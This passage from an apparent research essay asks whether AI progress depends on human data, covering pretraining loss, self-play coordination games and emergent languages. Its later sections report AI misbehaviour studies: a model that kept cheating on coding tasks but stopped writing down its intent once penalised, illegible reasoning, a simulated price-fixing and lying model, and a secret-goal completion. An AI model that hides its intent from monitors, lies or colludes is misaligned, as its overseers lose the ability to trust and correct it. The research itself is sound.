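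OpenAI's other measurements support the same conclusion for the years before 2026. Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, except in GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

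Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much the later stages of training contribute in models with public weights. Among reasoning models whose bases predict text equally well, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the best open models gained 10 points a year, models with equally good bases would gain about 5. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models such as OpenAI's. Those 5 points also depend partly on human data, since the later stages include demonstrations and tasks that people made.

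The timing of the mathematical breakthroughs suggests that pretraining mattered as well. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, well below GPT-4's 0.91. But by then OpenAI had also had more time to improve its reinforcement learning. To separate the two effects, a company could apply the same reinforcement learning to an old base model and a new one, and give both the same number of attempts at a problem that AI solved in 2026.

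### The supply of human text

Sutskever said in 2024 that the supply of data had peaked. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. Patel and Han describe a large model as trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens. If that is right, the largest training sets are already about the size of the stock, though some of their contents may be synthetic or repeated.

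Pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. If a shortage of text had stopped pretraining from improving, the loss should have levelled off. OpenAI measured 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from these figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

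Loss is an average of negative natural logarithms, as in the kettle example, so it converts into the probability that a model typically gives to the right token:

| Level reported by OpenAI | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

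At the recent rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months. At the earlier rate it would take almost three years.

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump came from OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with far more computing power than before. If so, the fast rate may not last. Pachocki is more optimistic and says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

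The measurement has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz reports that the sample of code is small, that OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Progress on code may also overstate progress elsewhere. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) suggests that some gains come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. More code would lower the loss on this test even if the model learned nothing new about medicine or history.

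A shortage of text therefore probably contributed little to the flat years, since the stock of human writing can't have grown enough in early 2026 to end them. Text may still be scarce, because loss can fall through more computing power, better algorithms, better filtering or synthetic data, and OpenAI's curve doesn't distinguish among these. Forethought thinks limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the benefit of larger pretraining runs. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They warn that if it adds little, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they know of no particular reason to expect this.

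### Data above human level

Forethought is less concerned about the quantity of text than about its quality and coverage once AI systems surpass the people they learned from.

Filtering and expert demonstrations can improve data only until it matches the best human work, a level that Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling". A developer whose model has learned from mediocre medical answers can hire better doctors, but once the data matches the best doctors' work, the AI has to produce better data itself. It might work on a question for a day and then train itself to give the resulting answer immediately. It could also practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought therefore expects progress to slow at the ceiling but not stop.

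Coverage is a problem because an AI that makes discoveries moves beyond what existing texts explain. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design they run on, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. If an AI invented a replacement, none of this material would exist for it. Adding the AI's own paper on the invention to the next model's training data would help only a little, because current models need to see a concept in many contexts. The AI would have to write a large and varied literature itself, and Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture containing some human text. Forethought calls this burden a "paradigm tax".

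Forethought still expects AI research to accelerate once AI systems can do it themselves. For example, three successive advances might take 12, 6 and 3 months with suitable human data. If lacking that data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. The argument depends on the percentage delay staying about the same. If the delays were 50%, 200% and 500%, every advance would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought's reason to expect a constant percentage delay is that every new method starts without a literature, but later methods could also be harder to explain or test than earlier ones.

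On this view, AI systems depend heavily on human data to reach human level, and after that it is an accelerant. Even superhuman systems would still find it useful for learning particular jobs. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and surroundings for four months, which would give an AI more than 300 years of experience per job.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the largest bet on a different route. He became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind, and in April the company raised $1.1 billion, which Kahn describes as the largest seed round, or first major investment, ever in Europe. The company is committed to reaching superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning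 that it rejects large language models, and says it plans to build "superlearners". In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for what Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, calls a self-learning AI. A commitment to reinforcement learning doesn't by itself exclude human data, since OpenAI and Anthropic use reinforcement learning too.

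Three of the six "cofounders" who joined Ineffable by September, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked with Silver on AlphaStar. They know first-hand how hard it is to train without human data, since a small test version of AlphaStar did far worse without human games. These reports describe Ineffable's money, staff and chips but no experimental result, so the company is evidence only that some well-informed researchers and investors think the approach is worth trying.

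### Oak Lab

Sutton left Keen Technologies, a start-up run by the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with Javed in July 2026. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners led an investment in the lab, which Javed announced in November. The firms have not disclosed the amount (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

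Sequoia's interview with the founders is a good source on their plans, though the firm has a financial interest in their success. The founders mainly object that a language model's weights stop changing once people start using the model. Javed does not object to the earlier stages of training and says, "We can do as much pre-training as we want."

Catastrophic forgetting makes it hard to let a model keep learning. If a user corrects a model and training adjusts all its weights to fit that one example, the model can lose some of what it knew before. Sutton proposes two remedies. One is to give each weight its own learned step size, so that a new example changes the relevant weights and barely moves the rest. The other is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights to the network. Ordinary training starts with random weights, but they become less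 varied as training continues. The new units restore some of that variety, and further training shows which of them are useful.

Javed says that Oak Lab can't apply these methods to an existing language model, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge. The lab would need to train a new foundation model from the start. That model could still learn from human text, and Javed expects future systems to encounter human culture as part of their experience. Success therefore wouldn't necessarily show that human data is unnecessary.

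The founders' argument against relying on human data, which they call the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulator, so no fixed dataset can cover everything an agent will meet. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Nobody could write the right training data until someone had worked out how such a drone should fly, but the drone could generate that data by flying. This is a good argument that human records are insufficient for some skills, but it is no reason to ignore them for skills that people have already described well, such as drafting a contract.

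Oak Lab's long-term target is a model with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed calls this impossible with current technology but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. At an H100 chip's efficiency, 20 watts would support 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, one-fiftieth of Cotra's estimate for a brain. Sutton expects efficiency to double every 18 months, which would bring a hundredfold gain in ten years and close that gap. But the target concerns the energy needed to run a model, so a model trained on the whole internet could meet it.

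### Results that would count as evidence

Either company could produce useful evidence without building a general intelligence, but it would have to document that its system started from random weights and learned without human text, video or demonstrations. It would also have to document that no reward model trained on human preferences scored the system and no language model wrote its tasks, because either would bring in human data indirectly.

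Researchers could then give both the system and an untrained network the same 100 million or so words, about as much language as a child receives. If only the self-taught system learned the language and went on to reason like an adult, its general ability would have come from experience, and the text would have supplied only the language and facts. That would refute the claim that general intelligence requires large amounts of human data. Even a partial success would be informative if the system's advantage over the other network grew with the amount of experience.

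A test of the strong version of the cap would compare the same algorithm with and without initial training on human data, at several levels of computing power, on a task such as designing materials or running a chemistry laboratory. If the version without human data overtook the other and stayed ahead, the result would extend AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master beyond games. It would also be easier to interpret, because the two AlphaGo systems differed in design as well as in their use of human data. Superhuman play in another game would add little evidence, as would a helpful assistant that learned continually but started from a language model.

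Failure would be harder to interpret. If Ineffable spent all of its $1.1 billion renting H100 chips at an assumed $2 an hour, it would get 550 million hours, enough for about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations at full speed. That is four times what Grok 4's training used. Newer chips may do more computation per dollar, but chips rarely run at full speed and the company also has salaries to pay. The budget could be enough to show that learning from scratch takes about as much compute as starting from human text. If it takes 100 times as much, as it roughly did in the early stages of Go, the company could run out of money even though its founders were right in principle.

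## Tests of how alien the resulting systems are

Several systems trained without human data already beat people at particular games, so researchers can compare them with people and with systems trained on human data. Leaving goals aside, researchers can examine a system's concepts, conventions and failures, and test whether people can follow its reasoning. If a trait also appears in systems trained on human data, the lack of human data can't be its only cause.

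### Why self-play finds one answer in Go and many in teamwork

A convention is a choice that works only because others make the same one, such as driving on the left. Go leaves little room for conventions because it is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two separate training runs each reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Call the pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′), and let u be the first player's expected score, which the second player tries to keep low. Then

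u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

The first and third steps hold because the first player is already playing a best reply in each equilibrium, and the second and fourth hold because the second player is too. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Every equilibrium therefore gives the same score, called the value of the game, and a player from one run does as well against the other run's opponent as against its own. A human who plays worse than these opponents only raises the program's score.

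In cooperative games, swapping partners can sharply lower scores. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. If they choose different levers, they score nothing.

Suppose an agent practises with a copy of itself, and by chance both choose lever 3 slightly more often than the others. Lever 3 then earns slightly more, so training makes both agents choose it more often, and soon they always choose it and score 1. A second pair, trained separately, may settle on lever 7. If each pair settles on one of the nine full-value levers at random, agents from different pairs will match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. More training won't help, because each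 agent already plays perfectly with its own partner.

A careful player paired with a stranger would choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that both players can single out. Hu and colleagues' other-play method finds this answer by randomly relabelling the nine equal levers for each partner during training, so that agreeing on lever 3, for example, doesn't help. People often solve such problems with shared culture instead. Two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to Grand Central Station, but a system that had never encountered human records would have no reason to choose it.

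### Diplomacy with and without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and a player often needs another's support to advance. Support works only if it matches the supported move exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

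In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random weights. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78% over 26 games. For the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, where equally good players would average 14.3%.

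| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did no better among agents trained by its own method than among copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from people. The comparison isn't exact, since SearchBot was probably a weaker player, but DORA's difficulty clearly went beyond human conventions, as two self-taught agents were also alien to each other.

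The agent that started from human games had one further link to them. During its training games, the network that proposed its moves stayed fixed as an imitator of people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) took this idea further with an agent called Diplodocus. It maximises its expected score minus a penalty, λ, for departing from a model of human play. Once its planning has settled, the probability of each action a is proportional to

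τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that the human model gives the action and Q(a) is the expected score. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move would score 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses the rarer move 23% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses it more than 99.9% of the time. Diplodocus uses a mixture of λ values to predict the other players and a low value to choose its own moves, so it plays well while expecting the others to play like people.

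The researchers tested agents including Diplodocus and DORA in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. DORA's average score was 13%, close to an equal share of about 14% for each of the seven players, so its unfamiliar conventions took away its superhuman strength, but it could still compete with people.

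Starting from human data did not by itself preserve human conventions. An agent that began as an imitator and then trained by unrestricted self-play moved steadily away from human play. Against a mixed population of agents, it scored 15%, just above DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. As in StarCraft II, keeping the agent close to human play throughout training helped more than starting from human data.

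Bakhtin and colleagues argue that in cooperative games self-play can't guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power. For example, an agent that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. In principle, then, an agent needs human data or contact with people to fit in with arbitrary human conventions at a first meeting. But this ability is narrow, and a system could acquire it after becoming generally intelligent.

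### Hanabi and Overcooked with human partners

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints about colour or number, and try to lay down up to 25 cards in the right order. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by ordinary self-play. These agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one another. One agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card".

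Hu and colleagues then randomly swapped the colours for each player during training, so that the agents could not easily give any particular colour a private meaning. This raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32. When the agents also had to predict which cards were playable, it rose to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an agent trained this way, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent scored about 21 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so an agent that cooperates well with other machines may still be a poor partner for people.

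This improvement required no human games, though the researchers had to specify that colours are interchangeable. Human games can help further. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi agents that stayed close to human play were better partners for strangers than human experts with over 500 hours of experience. The experts usually play with people they know, which made the test harder for them. Researchers also need human games to build realistic test partners. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) based its simulated players on more than 100,000 human games.

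Evidence from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, is more mixed. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play) to agents trained with a model of human players. In a study with 60 people, the agents trained with the human model scored higher in three of the five kitchen layouts and about the same in the others. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for that soup while its human partner filled the other.

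Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the human model's erratic behaviour exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later experiments gave it some support. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents by self-play and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 versions. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than an agent trained with a human model, and people preferred it. Variety in skill was important, because without the beginners and half-trained partners, the agent's deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

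The human model in that comparison had learned from only about 50 minutes of recorded play, if the recordings ran at the same speed as the later games. So the result shows that varied machine partners can be better than a crude model of people, but it doesn't show that good human data would be useless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that another agent, trained on a range of conventions, did better than an expert human partner when each played with 25 people.

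Varying the kitchens can also help. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play across billions of generated layouts. In a study with 80 people, these agents scored lower than the best method that had trained on the test kitchens, but people rated them the best partners and collided with them least. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both kitchens and partners, and their agent scored highest of the six tested with 73 people. In a simpler foraging game with new partners and new locations, agents trained with varied environments alone earned about half as much as agents trained with both kinds of variation.

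Even a varied set of practice partners may lack a preference that a human player has. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. All of the agent's practice partners had learned to make onion soup, so it ignored the player's moves and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

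In Overcooked, narrow training causes much of the trouble, and researchers can fix much of it without human data. This works because a kitchen allows only a modest number of sensible conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. There are about 10<sup>158</sup> ways to pair 100 words with 100 meanings, so no set of practice partners could cover every possible vocabulary. For conventions as numerous and arbitrary as those of language, the lack of human data does cause the trouble, although an adaptable system could make up for it through contact with people.

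### Human and unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so researchers can use it to test directly whether a self-taught system develops human concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took concepts that traditional chess programs can calculate, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They tried to predict each concept's score from a weighted sum of the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. If these numbers predict the score better than the raw board does, the network has probably computed something related to the concept.

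This worked for many concepts. Early in training, AlphaZero's judgement of a position depended mostly on material, the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important much later, as they do for many human learners. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. But AlphaZero did not repeat the history of human chess, and the predictions of its concepts were incomplete. The method also shows only a correlation, so AlphaZero may not use a concept in the way a player does. Still, the result is good evidence that some human chess concepts reflect the structure of the game rather than players' habits. AlphaGo Zero provides similar evidence, because its network predicted professional moves almost as often as a network trained to imitate human players.

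McGrath's team could look only for concepts people had already defined. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched for new ones. They found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games, then used the network's training history to select complex positions that might illustrate unfamiliar concepts. Four leading grandmasters studied examples and then did better on other positions involving the same concepts.

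So a concept can be new to people and still be one they can learn. But four players are a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples. If AlphaZero has concepts that nobody could teach, this method would have filtered them out.

A lack of human training data is probably not the main reason AI systems develop unfamiliar concepts. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced systems will probably keep everyday concepts such as "dog" and "tree", because there may be no better way to identify the same things. It predicts unfamiliar concepts in physics and mathematics, where people have also replaced their own concepts many times. That reasoning applies equally to systems that begin with human text. For example, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games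 Conjecture in October 2026. The AI had first trained on human text, but according to Aaronson, Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

### Whether different models converge

If the world leads learners to certain concepts, models trained on different data should come to represent things similarly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. As image models and language models get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as alike. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's theory of ideal forms.

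Researchers can measure this agreement by comparing neighbours. For each photograph, they find the ten others that an image model represents most similarly, then do the same with a language model, using the photographs' captions. If four of the ten match, the overlap is 0.4. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items at once.

These scores can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Larger networks usually have more layers, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure the scores expected from chance alone. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*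 (2026), larger models still agreed more about neighbours after the correction, but the rise with model size in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared.

However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend, so models may still be converging overall. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models and finds an average CKA of 0.864 for those with random weights, but 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their shared network design. The trained models also agreed more in how they represented their input than in how they reasoned about it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what models are converging towards.

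All this evidence has the same weakness on the question of human data, because the language models learned from human text and the image models from photographs that people mostly took of things that interested them. The models might be similar because their data comes from the same world or because it reflects a human view of that world. Comparing a language model with a system that learned without human data, such as Cowsik and colleagues' self-taught program predictor, would be more informative. If the two became more alike as both improved, a shared human view could not fully explain the similarity.

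### How superhuman Go programs lose to simple tricks

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program that had learned mainly by self-play. Its attacks showed that KataGo often fails to protect a group that forms a closed ring. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, which creates the ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo responds too late to save the ring, whereas strong human players readily notice when a large group is in danger.

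One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used the trick without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. The trick also worked against other programs, including Leela Zero, so the weakness isn't limited to one training run.

This doesn't contradict the proof about zero-sum games, which applies to exact equilibrium strategies. A neural network only approximates one, and it may be badly wrong about positions that were rare in its training. DORA, which beat top human players at two-player Diplomacy, had a similar problem. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it, and that opponent won about 90% of their games. They note that a fixed agent is particularly easy to exploit in a game with simultaneous moves.

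This weakness has been hard to fix. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports three attempts. Two trained the program against such attacks, and the third replaced its network with a different type in case the original design caused the weakness. New versions of the ring attack still beat all the defended programs. Go ought to be a favourable case, because the programs are far above human level on average and playing well doesn't conflict with playing safely.

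Systems trained on human data fail just as strangely. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) tested an image classifier trained on photographs that people had labelled. It correctly labelled one photograph a panda, but after they changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, it labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99% confidence. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that the language model GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but much less often name her son when given her name.

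Alien failures can therefore also occur in systems trained on human data. A more likely common cause is that training rewards good results on typical cases and leaves the network's behaviour on other cases largely unchecked. Training on human games might not have prevented the ring weakness, since such rings are rare in games between people. Researchers could test this by training KataGo's network on human games alone and running the same search for weaknesses.

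### Languages that agents invent

The private hints in Hanabi are a very simple invented language. Researchers have also given agents arbitrary symbols and rewarded them for communicating successfully. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had one agent question another about an object's colour, shape and style. With a large vocabulary, the agents succeeded by using codes that people would find hard to interpret. They came closer to using separate words for separate properties only when the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory.

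*Anti-efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) also found that agents used their longest messages for the most common things, whereas people tend to use short words for them. The reward did not penalize long messages. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the pattern became more like human language. At least some of the strangeness therefore came from the lack of pressures that shape human speech, such as effort and limited memory, and not just from the lack of human examples.

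Agents can also lose a human language they have already learned. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents first on human negotiations and then with reinforcement learning. When both agents kept changing, their messages drifted away from English. The researchers prevented this by keeping one agent fixed, which is similar to what later worked in Diplomacy.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning unreadable

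Reasoning models might drift in the same way, because a reward for correct answers doesn't require readable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild case. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many, though not Anthropic's, wrote partly unreadable reasoning followed by a clear answer. The reasoning was less readable on harder questions. When Jose allowed a model to use only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts apparently helped it answer. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be correct. The strange text may therefore be partly a by-product of training rather than a more efficient language.

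OpenAI's results are more reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one model could detect particular kinds of behaviour in another by reading its reasoning. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce this ability, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. These results are compatible with the less reassuring ones, since a reader may grasp what a model is about to do without understanding every sentence.

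Readable reasoning can also be misleading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention. Its English remained clear, so a lack of human data did not cause the loss of information.

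All these models learned readable language from human text, and later training sometimes made their language less readable. Developers can slow this decline by rewarding readability, as DeepSeek did. A system trained from scratch would have no human language to preserve, so the lack of human data would directly make its reasoning unreadable. People would have to infer what its messages meant from its behavior, much as Hu and colleagues worked out the meaning of their Hanabi agents' hints by counting which action followed each one.

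## Whether human data makes AI safer

Human data may make AI safer by keeping its reasoning familiar enough for people to follow, which makes the system easier to check. But human data also brings powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them.

### Familiarity and time

A developer who leaves out human data can expect slower progress and a less familiar system, but hopes for a higher limit on capability and freedom from human mistakes. For safety, the delay may help everyone else if researchers use the time well, even though it hurts the developer. A higher limit on capability makes a system more dangerous if its goals are wrong.

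A simple model shows how the preferred route can change. Suppose that, if developers finished both today, a self-taught system would be R times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one trained on human data. Suppose also that the self-taught system takes D years longer to build, and that safety research halves the risk from either kind every h years. If each is judged on the day it arrives, the self-taught system is

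R × 2<sup>−D/h</sup>

times as risky as the other. It is the safer choice if D is greater than h × log<sub>2</sub> R. The numbers below are invented.

| | Fast safety research | Slow safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk from unfamiliarity (R) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Extra years to build (D) | 10 | 10 |
| Years for research to halve the risk (h) | 5 | 20 |
| Risk of the self-taught system relative to the other | 0.5 | 1.4 |

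The first column fits someone who thinks researchers can make steady progress before powerful systems exist. The second fits someone who thinks researchers learn mainly by examining working systems, so they would have little to examine during the delay.

Both columns hold only if nobody takes the faster route in the meantime. Human text is already on the internet, so one laboratory's decision to ignore it would not slow its rivals. Governments could forbid everyone to use it, but if they could enforce that, they could instead make everyone wait ten years before finishing a system trained on human data, which would gain the time and keep the familiarity. The delay is therefore a weak reason to prefer learning from scratch, and the choice depends more on whether human data produces systems that people can understand and trust.

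### Characters learned from text

The main argument that human data makes AI safer comes from the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, because it can't predict a story or a forum argument without representing what the people in it want. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users. If they are right, people can predict a chatbot's behaviour largely by asking what sort of character it is playing.

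The account explains a strange experimental result. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on the code made a malicious character more probable. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training did not have this broad effect, because a helpful programmer would also comply. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

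Some evidence comes from the networks' internal activity. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Another team found a direction in several models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

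If the account is right, dangerous behaviour should come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Auditors could also look for deception by comparing a model's internal activity with its activity when it reads about human liars. A network that learned from random weights without human data would not allow this comparison. Marks and colleagues note that the agency of a self-taught Go program can't be based on human characters, because the program never encountered any.

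They are unsure how complete the account is, and they point out a bias in the evidence. Patterns that a network keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns it develops later, so researchers may mostly find what the account predicts. A model can also behave in familiar ways and still behave badly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations in a simulation where it ran a business and had to maximise profit. An auditor who has studied business fraud would know to look for this, but only because people do the same.

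### Stories about AI

Because the Assistant is an AI, a model can also draw on what people have written about AI, including stories about murderous computers such as the one in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from essays about AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that any of its later training encouraged this goal.

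*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such writing by training four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the main pretraining collection. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% generated documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

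The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. One group of scenarios was taken from articles and the other from textbooks. The generated documents covered situations like those from the articles but not those from the textbooks.

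| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results show that the good examples taught the model more than the answers to particular questions. Adding good examples also helped far more than removing bad ones. All four models then had the same fine-tuning and preference training. After this, when also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The added documents lowered scores on seven tests of ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage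 points.

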